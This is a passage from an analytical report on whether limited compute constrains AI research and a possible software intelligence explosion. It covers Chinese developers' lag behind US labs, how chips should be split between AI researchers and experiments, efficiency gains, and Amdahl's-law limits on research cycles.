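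Academics still write most papers on large general-purpose models. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted 4,851 papers from academia and 1,425 from industry between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four chips.

Papers that use more hardware also receive only slightly more citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected papers from three leading language-processing conferences and measured the computing capability of each paper's largest reported set-up by the number of chips and their peak speed. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capability had 84 to 90 percent of the total each year but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points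 in a paper's citation rank. After accounting for topic, year and other factors, hardware explained less than half a percentage point of the variation in rank.

This is weak evidence that research needs little compute. Only 38.5 percent of the papers gave both the type and number of chips, and none of the figures include how long the chips ran. In Hao and colleagues' survey, 46 percent of respondents whose papers stated a number of chips had used more than that, sometimes for experiments they left out. Many papers also start from a model that a company has already trained, so most of the compute behind these results does not appear in the papers. In Hao and colleagues' collection, nearly half of the papers study how to use finished models and 13 percent study pretraining.

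### Chinese developers under export controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, competes much more directly with the frontier. Training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with the 30.84 million H100 hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. A university group with four H800s would need about 80 years for the same training run, so having little compute means something very different for such a group than for DeepSeek.

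The 2.788 million hours cover only the final training run. Epoch AI and Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute that went to final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its R&D took between 12 million and 29 million hours in total.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves compute by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It also uses a technique called latent attention to compress the information it stores about earlier tokens, and much of its training arithmetic used low-precision numbers. V4's attention mechanism compresses the stored information more heavily. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as the previous version.

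The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
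| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15 (speculative) | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, released four months after GPT-5, came within four points of it using about a sixteenth of the compute. It also scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, so its developers had much better algorithms than OpenAI had in 2023.

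DeepSeek has nonetheless kept increasing its compute. In the technical report for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company attributes the model's narrower knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to "fewer total training FLOPs" (operations) and promises more pretraining compute. Training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴, almost three times as many, for the larger V4 model, using the common approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. The V3 estimate matches Epoch AI's figure.

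### What Chinese developers say about compute

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American compute exceeded China's by one to two orders of magnitude. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while meeting delivery requirements took most of his own team's compute, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

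Lin also said his team did not have enough compute to run every pretraining experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on a 1.8-billion-parameter proxy. He thought scarcity also forces teams to design algorithms and computing systems together, which richer laboratories have less reason to do.

Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, put more weight on people's willingness to take risks. He said that Chinese teams can usually reproduce something within months once others have shown that it works, but that too few people try unproven ideas such as continual learning. He also named lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, as a constraint, but attributed the caution to the business environment and culture. These are the opinions of people competing for chips and investment, and neither Lin nor Yao gave figures showing how much each cause matters.

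### How far behind they are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in this period. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time since the leading closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one.

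The gap averaged 8 index points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that many points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the lag looks longer when measured this way. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

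Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about seven months behind closed ones on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different combined index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, though the best closed models had improved by then. DeepSeek estimated its own lag at roughly three to six months.

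Epoch AI's comparison ended before several stronger Chinese models were released. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn closed developers their revenue. They thought DeepSeek's celebrated R1, released in January 2025, had not been useful for such work.

All of these lags are shorter than the compute gap alone would produce. Effective compute in the largest runs grows 12- to 15-fold a year, so a developer with the same algorithms as the leader and a sixteenth of the compute would be about a year behind. A four-month lag implies only a 2.4-fold shortage of effective compute, so something else must have made up the remaining factor of about 7. That factor is about 4 for a six-month lag and 2.5 for eight and a half months.

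These factors are rough. The estimate for GPT-5's compute is speculative, and Epoch AI has no estimate for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which led the field later. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, the difference in compute alone would put the follower only about nine months behind.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

Some of the difference probably comes from methods that use chips more efficiently, and several of these began with small groups. The Muon optimizer, for example, came from the NanoGPT speed contest. Moonshot AI used it to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 after developing a fix for unstable training. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said Muon doubled the value of each training token. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4.

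V4 also uses a modified version of hyper-connections, a method that researchers outside DeepSeek developed for passing information between layers. The original version often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so the company added a mathematical constraint that keeps signals from growing through the network. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention that many developers now use, came from a Stanford group in 2022. It gives the same answer as ordinary attention, so testing it does not require a large training run.

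A small group could find the ideas behind the transformer, Muon and hyper-connections, but Muon and hyper-connections needed further work at large scale before they were reliable. DeepSeek, which developed its own methods, such as latent attention, had a substantial cluster.

Followers also save compute because leaders have already tested some of the ideas. In the previous section's example, each success took 59 units of compute, of which 49 went to failed ideas. A follower that knows which idea works needs only the remaining 10 units. It can sometimes learn this from a paper or a rival's product, although developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

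A follower can also train on a stronger model's answers, a form of distillation, and so gain some of what the leader's compute produced without repeating the experiments. DeepSeek uses distillation in V4, but the teachers it describes are specialist models that it trained itself. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much Chinese models have learned from American ones.

A laboratory at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy. If copying explains most of the missing factor, the short lag is weak evidence of how fast automated researchers could advance on fixed chips. The methods invented by groups with little compute are better evidence that automated researchers could advance this way, but those groups were also buying more compute when they published them.

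Leading American companies can also read DeepSeek's reports and use its methods in much larger training runs, and they seldom disclose when they do. Some progress at the frontier may therefore come from groups with less compute, which would make the lag a poor measure of their contribution.

Comparisons make groups with little compute look better than they are on average, because they rarely include the groups that tried and failed. Epoch AI compares the best open model on each day with the best closed one, so it selects for success on both sides. At the end of 2025, the best models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were within two points of each other on the index, so one lucky success is unlikely to explain the result. But all three companies had already survived years of competition, and the index leaves out companies that gave up.

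### How much of the lag is due to compute

The compute gap alone would put Chinese developers nine months to a year behind, which is enough to explain the entire lag. But weaker talent or data could also have lengthened the lag if copying shortened it by more.

As a rough comparison, American companies with plenty of chips have also trailed OpenAI. Epoch AI's speculative estimates imply that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, which was 2.6 points below the best OpenAI model at the start of that month. Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scored 6.1 points below that model.

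If Meta's shortfall reflects talent, data and timing, and Moonshot had the same handicaps, these would account for a little over 40 percent of Moonshot's gap, leaving almost 60 percent for compute. This estimate is very crude, since it rests on two companies whose scores have overlapping uncertainty ranges. Compute would account for more if Moonshot's researchers are better than Meta's, which they may be. This estimate and the calculation from effective compute together suggest that compute explains at least half of the lag and possibly all of it.

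## How should fixed compute be divided between AI researchers and their experiments?

A laboratory staffed by people can give all its research chips to experiments. If its researchers are AIs, it has to divide a fixed number of chips between running the researchers and testing their ideas.

### The best split

Call the laboratory's total research compute 1, and let s be the share that runs AI researchers. Experiments get 1 − s. Let a be the cognitive labor that a chip's worth of AI researchers produces, relative to today. Labor is then a·s, and the CES function gives research effort as

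F = [γ·(1−s)^ρ + (1−γ)·(a·s)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At the best split, moving one more chip from experiments to researchers gains exactly as much as it loses:

γ·(1−s)^(ρ−1) = (1−γ)·a^ρ·s^(ρ−1)

Solving for s gives

s/(1−s) = [((1−γ)/γ) · a^ρ]^(1/(1−ρ))

With γ = 0.5 and a = 1, half the chips should run researchers. Suppose AI researchers then become 100 times as productive per chip. If labor and compute are complements, with ρ = −0.4, the right side is 100^(−0.4/1.4), or 0.27, and the researchers' share falls to 21 percent. If they are substitutes, with ρ = 0.5, the right side is 100, and the share rises to 99 percent.

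| ρ (σ) | a = 1 | a = 10 | a = 100 | a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2) | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0 (1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 50% | 41% | 32% | 24% |
| −0.4 (0.71) | 50% | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| −1 (0.5) | 50% | 24% | 9% | 3% |

When AI researchers become more productive, each chip produces more thinking, which is a reason to run more researchers. But the laboratory also needs fewer chips for the same amount of thinking. If thinking cannot replace experiments, the researchers soon have more ideas than they can test, and the laboratory does better by moving chips to experiments. In the example with ρ = −0.4, labor still grows 42-fold because the remaining researchers are so much more productive. If thinking can replace experiments, the laboratory should give up most of its experiments and run researchers instead.

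Moving chips from researchers to experiments also raises the ceiling on research effort. With ρ = −0.4 and a = 100, effort rises 3.9-fold if the split stays at half and half, and 4.9-fold if the laboratory adjusts it. As a grows without limit, the researchers need almost no chips and experiments get twice as many as before, so the ceiling doubles from 5.7 to 11.3 times the starting effort. A laboratory that began with 5 percent of its chips running researchers would raise its ceiling by about 5 percent.

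### What the split reveals about substitution

The exponent on a in the formula, ρ/(1−ρ), equals σ − 1. So when researchers become 1 percent more productive per chip, the ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips changes by σ − 1 percent. An outsider who knew how productivity and the ratio had changed over time could work out σ. For example, if productivity rose tenfold, σ would be about 1.2 if the ratio went from 1:9 to 1:6, and about 0.9 if it went from 1:9 to 1:12.

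This assumes that laboratories divide their chips well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even a poor division shows what laboratories believe about the value of each input.

At the best split, a 1 percent rise in AI labor raises research effort by s percent, where s is the share of compute that goes to AI researchers. The earlier condition for accelerating progress, λs > β, therefore applies to this share. It is equivalent to r·s > 1, where r is the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, so the share would have to exceed about 83 percent at the lowest estimate and 53 percent at the highest.

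Numbers from Cunningham and colleagues lead to a similar requirement. Their calibration implies that progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Estimates of how inference compute trades off against training compute suggest that one point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. An extra point can meet the threshold only if inference makes up between half and nearly all of R&D spending, including salaries, depending on the estimate.

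### What laboratories report

OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold over six months. It did not give the share itself, but the share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

The company's internal agent token use grew only about 22-fold over the same period. If both figures cover the same work, each token took at least 4.5 times as much compute in July as in January, perhaps because staff switched to larger models. The number of AI researchers at work may therefore have grown much less than their share of the chips.

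OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. If usage follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average is about $3,800. Agents in a research organization of 2,000 people would then use about $7.5 million of inference a day. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. If half of that goes to R&D, a rough guess is that agents currently use 11 percent of R&D compute.

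The guess is proportional to the headcount, which is an assumption. The dollar figures also use customer prices, so the true share is probably below 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on inference's share of R&D spending and assumed it was still low compared with the shares of people and experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report this division to them and to outside auditors.

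The number of agents running is also far below the millions that a frontier laboratory's chips could support. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. That is about 25 hours, or one agent running day and night for each person in the research organization. With 2,000 people, that is about 2,000 agents at any moment of a working day.

OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. An episode in August suggests that its researchers wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed. Security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, cut the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments by 59 percent in a week. The allocation to other models rose 17 percent that week, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads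 OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

So researchers found other uses for the chips within days. This fits a shortage of compute, but it could also happen without one, because a company that has already paid for its chips would rather use them for low-value runs than leave them idle. The data cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not show how OpenAI divides compute between experiments and agents.

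### Why a rising share does not show that σ is above 1

A 100-fold rise in the researchers' share looks like the behavior of a company that finds labor a good substitute for experiments. But the formula assumes that AI does all the research, while today's laboratories also have people. Suppose people supply 1 unit of labor, and the laboratory's chips would supply a units if all of them ran AI researchers. Total labor is then 1 + a·s. With γ = 0.5, the best share is zero until a exceeds 1, because before that point every chip is worth more as an experiment. Beyond it, the best share is

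s = (a^σ − 1)/(a^σ + a)

| a | Best share, σ = 0.71 | Best share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 28% | 90% |
| 100 | 20% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 99.9% |

When labor and experiments are complements, with σ well below 1, the share of compute going to AI researchers rises 100-fold, from less than 0.3 percent just past the threshold to a peak of 28 percent. At this stage AI researchers are mostly doing work that people would otherwise do, so the rise shows that AI can replace human labor but is little evidence of whether labor can replace experiments. The share clearly distinguishes complements from substitutes only later, when it starts to fall for complements and keeps climbing for substitutes.

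Research also consists of many tasks, which AI systems become good enough to do at different times. Every newly automated task adds to the demand for inference, whatever σ is. Several reports fit this explanation. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code, and by August they were also using them heavily for technical help and for monitoring runs. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic got such figures by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one.

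Spending also seems to jump when a better model arrives. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, used OpenAI's chart to estimate the median researcher's daily spending at near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after a flat stretch in July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's tokens cost more than its predecessor's, part of the jump came from higher prices.

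Only a small part of the growth in token use comes from more people using agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, about 98 percent of OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, up from roughly 40 percent in August 2025. The number of users therefore grew about 2.5-fold, while token use grew 22-fold in half a year. OpenAI also sells the agent, as the article notes, so some of its internal use may be product testing.

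Better evidence on σ would come from a period in which agents came to need much less compute to run while the set of automated tasks changed little. Tadepalli's main estimate is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science benchmark falls 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the number of AI researchers each chip can run grows 100-fold in about four years.

### Customers as a third claim

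AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that customers used about half of its compute in 2025. R&D took nearly three-quarters in 2024, according to documents that OpenAI showed investors. These figures imply that R&D compute grew about threefold while the total grew 4.4-fold, though this is only approximate because the calculation mixes spending with chip capacity.

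A laboratory could stop serving customers and use those chips for research. If half its compute served customers, this would at most double research effort. With the illustrative λ of 0.6, progress would be about 1.5 times faster, but the speedup would fade as ideas got harder to find. The laboratory would also lose revenue that helps pay for more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world total.

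Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the two developers may not have enough control over the chips used for this to redirect them to research.

Once AI does most of the research, the number of chips a laboratory uses to serve customers has little effect on how it should divide the rest between AI researchers and experiments. The formula for the best split does not depend on total compute, so both shrink in proportion when fewer chips are left. Human staff change this somewhat because they supply labor without using chips. In the example with σ = 0.71, halving the research chips lowers the best share for AI researchers from 28 to 21 percent when a is 10, but only from 20.4 to 19.6 percent when a is 100.

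However, a model that is a better researcher will often be a better product too, so customers may offer more for the chips just as the laboratory finds more research uses for them.

### A model in which all compute runs researchers

In Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion, "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers, and their number is fixed. Tadepalli leaves the question of how to divide chips between uses to future research.

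An explosion in this model requires fast enough progress in both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the research output per chip on those tasks, which is a in the model). Doing the same task better also counts as greater efficiency, because Tadepalli treats improving quality and using less compute within a task as interchangeable. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining AI labor. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress.

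Capability and efficiency each have their own returns, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli pools four estimates to get an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, and compares it with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, in logarithms, puts the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

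Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated draws from the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are weak and come from different periods. The finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws is firmer, and it makes efficiency the more likely obstacle.

Including experiments would raise the threshold that efficiency returns have to exceed. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute (σ) is 1 and γ is 0.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 2. If Tadepalli's estimates are roughly log-normal, about 8 percent of draws exceed 2, compared with 56 percent that exceed 1. The threshold would keep rising if labor and experiment compute are complements, and would fall back toward 1 if they are substitutes.

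## Do efficiency gains loosen the limit?

The research equation so far assumes that when algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers but no more experiments. Davidson objects in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that research needs experiments, not chips as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labor and experiments would then grow together, and no fixed input would cap progress.

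### Cheaper tests and a moving frontier

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for experiments, or 365,000 chip-days a year. Its standard test trains a model to a fixed level of performance and takes 900 chip-days. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same test takes 300 chip-days the next year and 100 the year after. The laboratory's largest training run still takes 90,000 chip-days every year, but the better algorithms make the resulting model better each time.

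| Year | Chip-days for the original test | Original tests per year | Original test as a share of the largest run | Tests per year at 1% of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 406 | 1/100 | 406 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,217 | 1/300 | 406 |
| 3 | 100 | 3,650 | 1/900 | 406 |

Davidson's argument rests on the third column, and Whitfill and Wu's reply rests on the last. The near-frontier form of their model measures experiments against the largest training run. If that run absorbs every efficiency gain, both sides of the ratio grow by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

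In a forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors tentatively suggested that a laboratory could use efficiency gains to train models of the same capability with less compute each year, instead of training more capable ones. In the example, the largest run would shrink to 10,000 chip-days by the third year, and a test at 1 percent of its size would take 100 chip-days. The same chips could then run nine times as many near-frontier tests.

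The laboratory would get many more AI researchers this way, but not smarter ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this an "efficiency explosion", as distinct from an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. A commenter on the forum suggested that the laboratory could first build up a huge workforce of AI researchers that each need little compute, then use it to develop much more capable models. If efficiency had risen 100-fold by then, a run of the original 90,000 chip-days would have 100 times its original effective compute. But the laboratory would never have tested its methods at that scale, and some of them might fail. A company with strong competitors might also be unwilling to stop improving its best model for long.

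### What the next discovery needs

So the disagreement is about whether the next discovery needs a run at today's capability level or at the largest possible size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson describes a similar question as a crux in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, namely whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

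Some discoveries clearly do not need a large training run. A faster way to compute attention gives the same answer at any model size, and researchers can look for a better way to reach GPT-2's level using GPT-2-sized models. Other discoveries may need a large run, such as a fix for a training failure that nobody has reproduced in a small model, or finding which of two methods works better at large scale when their ranking changes with size.

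The size of a useful test could also grow, but more slowly than the largest run. Tests did so in Barnett's catalog of past innovations, but they still grew too fast for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips at the returns to research effort, r, that Chan and colleagues report.

The extra tests would not need extra data because, as Forethought points out, a laboratory can use the same data in every experiment. But Forethought sees an obstacle in methods that work better with more training compute. If algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r is half as large as the historical record suggests. Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for acceleration even if the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as algorithms improved. Forethought's "half" is an illustration, but Gundlach and colleagues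 estimate that gains that depend on scale make up far more than half of past progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies errors in opposite directions in some earlier analyses, which left out scale-dependent innovations but also used estimates of software progress that were too low. The two corrections could roughly cancel. Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1 in their calibration because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate they cite, r is 2.1. Halving that to account for scale-dependent methods gives 1.05.

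### When labor and experiments become cheaper at different rates

If the same efficiency gain applies to both uses of compute, the research equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(A·K, A·K_inference/c)^λ

This calculation leaves out human labor because AI researchers soon far outnumber people. Doubling A doubles both inputs, and therefore research effort, for any elasticity of substitution σ. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r exceeds 1. With the illustrative values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15 percent. If experiments did not get cheaper and labor and compute were complements, each doubling would eventually lower the growth rate by 24 percent.

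Running AI researchers and running experiments may not become more efficient at the same rate. The forum discussion therefore produced a version with a separate efficiency for each, A_L for AI researchers and A_E for experiments. Each efficiency has its own diminishing-returns exponent (β_L or β_E) and its own returns to research effort (r_L = λ/β_L or r_E = λ/β_E). In this version, research effort is F(A_E·K, A_L·K_inference/c), and it improves both efficiencies.

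Strong returns on just one of the two sides are enough for an explosion only if labor and experiments are substitutes. To see why, let S be the running total of F^λ over time. When β is positive, each kind of efficiency eventually grows in proportion to S^(1/β), with its own β, so the one with the larger β falls behind.

- If σ is above 1, the faster-growing input determines research effort. One of r_L and r_E above 1 is enough.
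- If σ equals 1, both inputs contribute according to their weights. The condition is γ·r_E + (1−γ)·r_L > 1.
- If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input determines research effort. Both r_L and r_E must be above 1.

Participants in the discussion reached the same conditions for substitutes and complements, but noted an exception for complements. If β_L is negative, labor efficiency can explode by itself, though Whitfill and Wu consider a negative exponent fairly implausible.

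In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study many linked research sectors and find that growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback between them overcomes diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues state the test using a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, is greater than 1. For two sectors and σ = 1, this test reduces to the weighted-average condition above.

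Suppose r_L is 1.5, r_E is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. If σ is 1, progress explodes because the average of r_L and r_E is 1.15, which is above 1. Progress also explodes if σ is higher, but not if it is lower. When σ is below 1, reducing the compute each experiment needs still helps. In the long run, the growth rate of labor efficiency then falls by about 5 percent each time labor efficiency doubles, compared with 24 percent if experiments always needed the same compute.

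Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord thinks that modelers have neglected this possibility. With complements, it occurs when β_L is zero and β_E equals λ. Experiment efficiency then grows exponentially, and the growth rate of labor efficiency itself rises exponentially.

The two-sector condition does not resolve Whitfill and Wu's objection, because A_E has to count useful experiments. If every useful test must stay a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, and that run absorbs all efficiency gains, then A_E never rises and r_E is zero. In that case, an explosion with complements again requires a negative β_L.

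Nobody seems to have estimated r_E directly. Tadepalli's very uncertain estimate of the returns to efficiency, just above 1, is a rough guide to r_L. If r_E is also near 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, we can't tell which side of the threshold the complements case falls on.

### What cheaper experiments imply about σ

Davidson's argument also affects the evidence on whether labor can replace compute. If better algorithms made experiments cheaper, the price of an experiment fell faster than the price per arithmetic operation that Whitfill and Wu used. In the forum discussion, one of them assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months and included this in the relative price, which lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper also gets 0.89 in a check that calculates compute prices differently, probably with the same adjustment.

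The adjustment seems to be incomplete. If efficiency multiplies compute in the research equation, it raises the number of experiments per employee and lowers their price, so it belongs on both sides of the regression. The drop from 2.58 to 0.89 implies that efficiency accounts for about 65 percent of the growth in the adjusted relative price. If all the variables grew steadily, adding efficiency to the quantity side would raise the estimate by about 0.65, to a σ of about 1.5. Labor and compute would still be substitutes, though weaker ones than in the main estimate. The near-frontier estimate doesn't change, because efficiency cancels out of the number of near-frontier experiments.

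### Three kinds of efficiency gain

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Testing ideas at a fixed capability level then takes less compute, and so does running automated researchers when a smaller model can do the same work.

Inference efficiency, by contrast, mainly increases the number of AI researchers each chip can run. It reduces the compute an experiment needs only if the experiment consists largely of running models, as evaluations and synthetic data generation do. Reinforcement learning does too, because the model has to generate the many attempts it learns from. As reinforcement learning makes up more of a lab's experiments, inference gains should save more of the compute that experiments need, and r_E should move closer to r_L.

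Faster code does the same computation in less time, so it can speed up both training and inference. It is also the easiest gain to verify, because the output should not change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking takes few resources, as in optimizing inference, than where it takes many, as in designing architectures. But the maximum speedup from faster code is low. If a kernel, one of the basic routines that run on a chip, is already 50 percent efficient, research can make it at most twice as fast.

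### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, a web page about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026.

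The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is good evidence that Claude improved at optimizing code, but similar gains are unlikely in full-scale training. If the arithmetic and the hardware stay the same, a 52-fold speedup is possible only when the original code uses less than 2 percent of what the hardware can do. Engineers have already put a great deal of work into large training runs. AlphaEvolve's gain on Gemini's training and the best agent's gain in METR's NanoGPT experiment were both under 2 percent.

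A small model also avoids many of the problems of large-scale training, such as time lost to communication between chips, hardware failures and memory shortages. Correctness is harder to check at scale too. A faster, less precise version of a model's last layer could pass a small test and still harm a large run, since Khatri and colleagues found that precision there mattered more in their larger models. The task rewards faster code rather than new training methods, so it has little bearing on whether the next important method will need a large run.

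Agents' skill at speeding up code may help most with experiments, because researchers often run the code for them only a few times. At $2 per chip-hour, a 900-chip-day test costs $43,200, and making it 10 percent faster saves $4,320. An engineer who needs 40 hours at $150 an hour would cost $6,000, so the laboratory leaves the code as it is. If an agent can do the job for $100, the laboratory should do it every time.

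Optimizing the code used for experiments would allow more near-frontier tests even if all other efficiency gains went into the largest run, because that run's code is already well optimized. A gain that sped up every run equally would not have this effect. The benefit would end once experiments ran as efficiently as the largest run.

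## What must still happen one step after another?

If each experiment uses less compute, a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips, but a researcher who needs one result before designing the next experiment still has to wait for it. Buying more chips does not always shorten that wait, so time can limit research even when a laboratory has enough chips.

Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips plans ten experiments of 30,000 chip-days each. It can run them side by side on 1,000 chips each and get all the results on day 30. Or it can run them one after another, each on all 10,000 chips for three days. That also takes 30 days, but each experiment can build on the ones before it. This laboratory is short of chips, and with twice as many it would finish in 15 days.

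Now suppose that no experiment can finish in less than ten days, however many chips it gets. Ten experiments that each depend on the one before then take 100 days. Each uses only 3,000 chips, and doubling the laboratory's chips saves no time. The laboratory is limited by wall-clock time, the calendar time that passes during a run.

The company employees who named slow experiments as their main constraint could have meant either shortage, since a run can be slow because it has few chips.

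### Amdahl's law for a research cycle

Amdahl's law comes from parallel computing. If a fraction f of some work becomes S times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. However large S becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1−f).

In a research cycle of 100 days, 40 might go to thinking, coding and analysis and 60 to waiting for runs. If the thinking, coding and analysis took no time, the 60 days of waiting would remain, so research would go at most 100/60, or about 1.67, times as fast. The table shows what happens when the runs change too.

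| Change to the cycle | Days between results | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking 10 times faster | 64 | 1.56 |
| Instant thinking | 60 | 1.67 |
| Runs half as long, thinking unchanged | 70 | 1.43 |
| Instant thinking, runs half as long | 30 | 3.3 |
| Instant thinking, runs a tenth as long | 6 | 16.7 |
| Instant thinking, a new run every 20 days | 20 | 5 |

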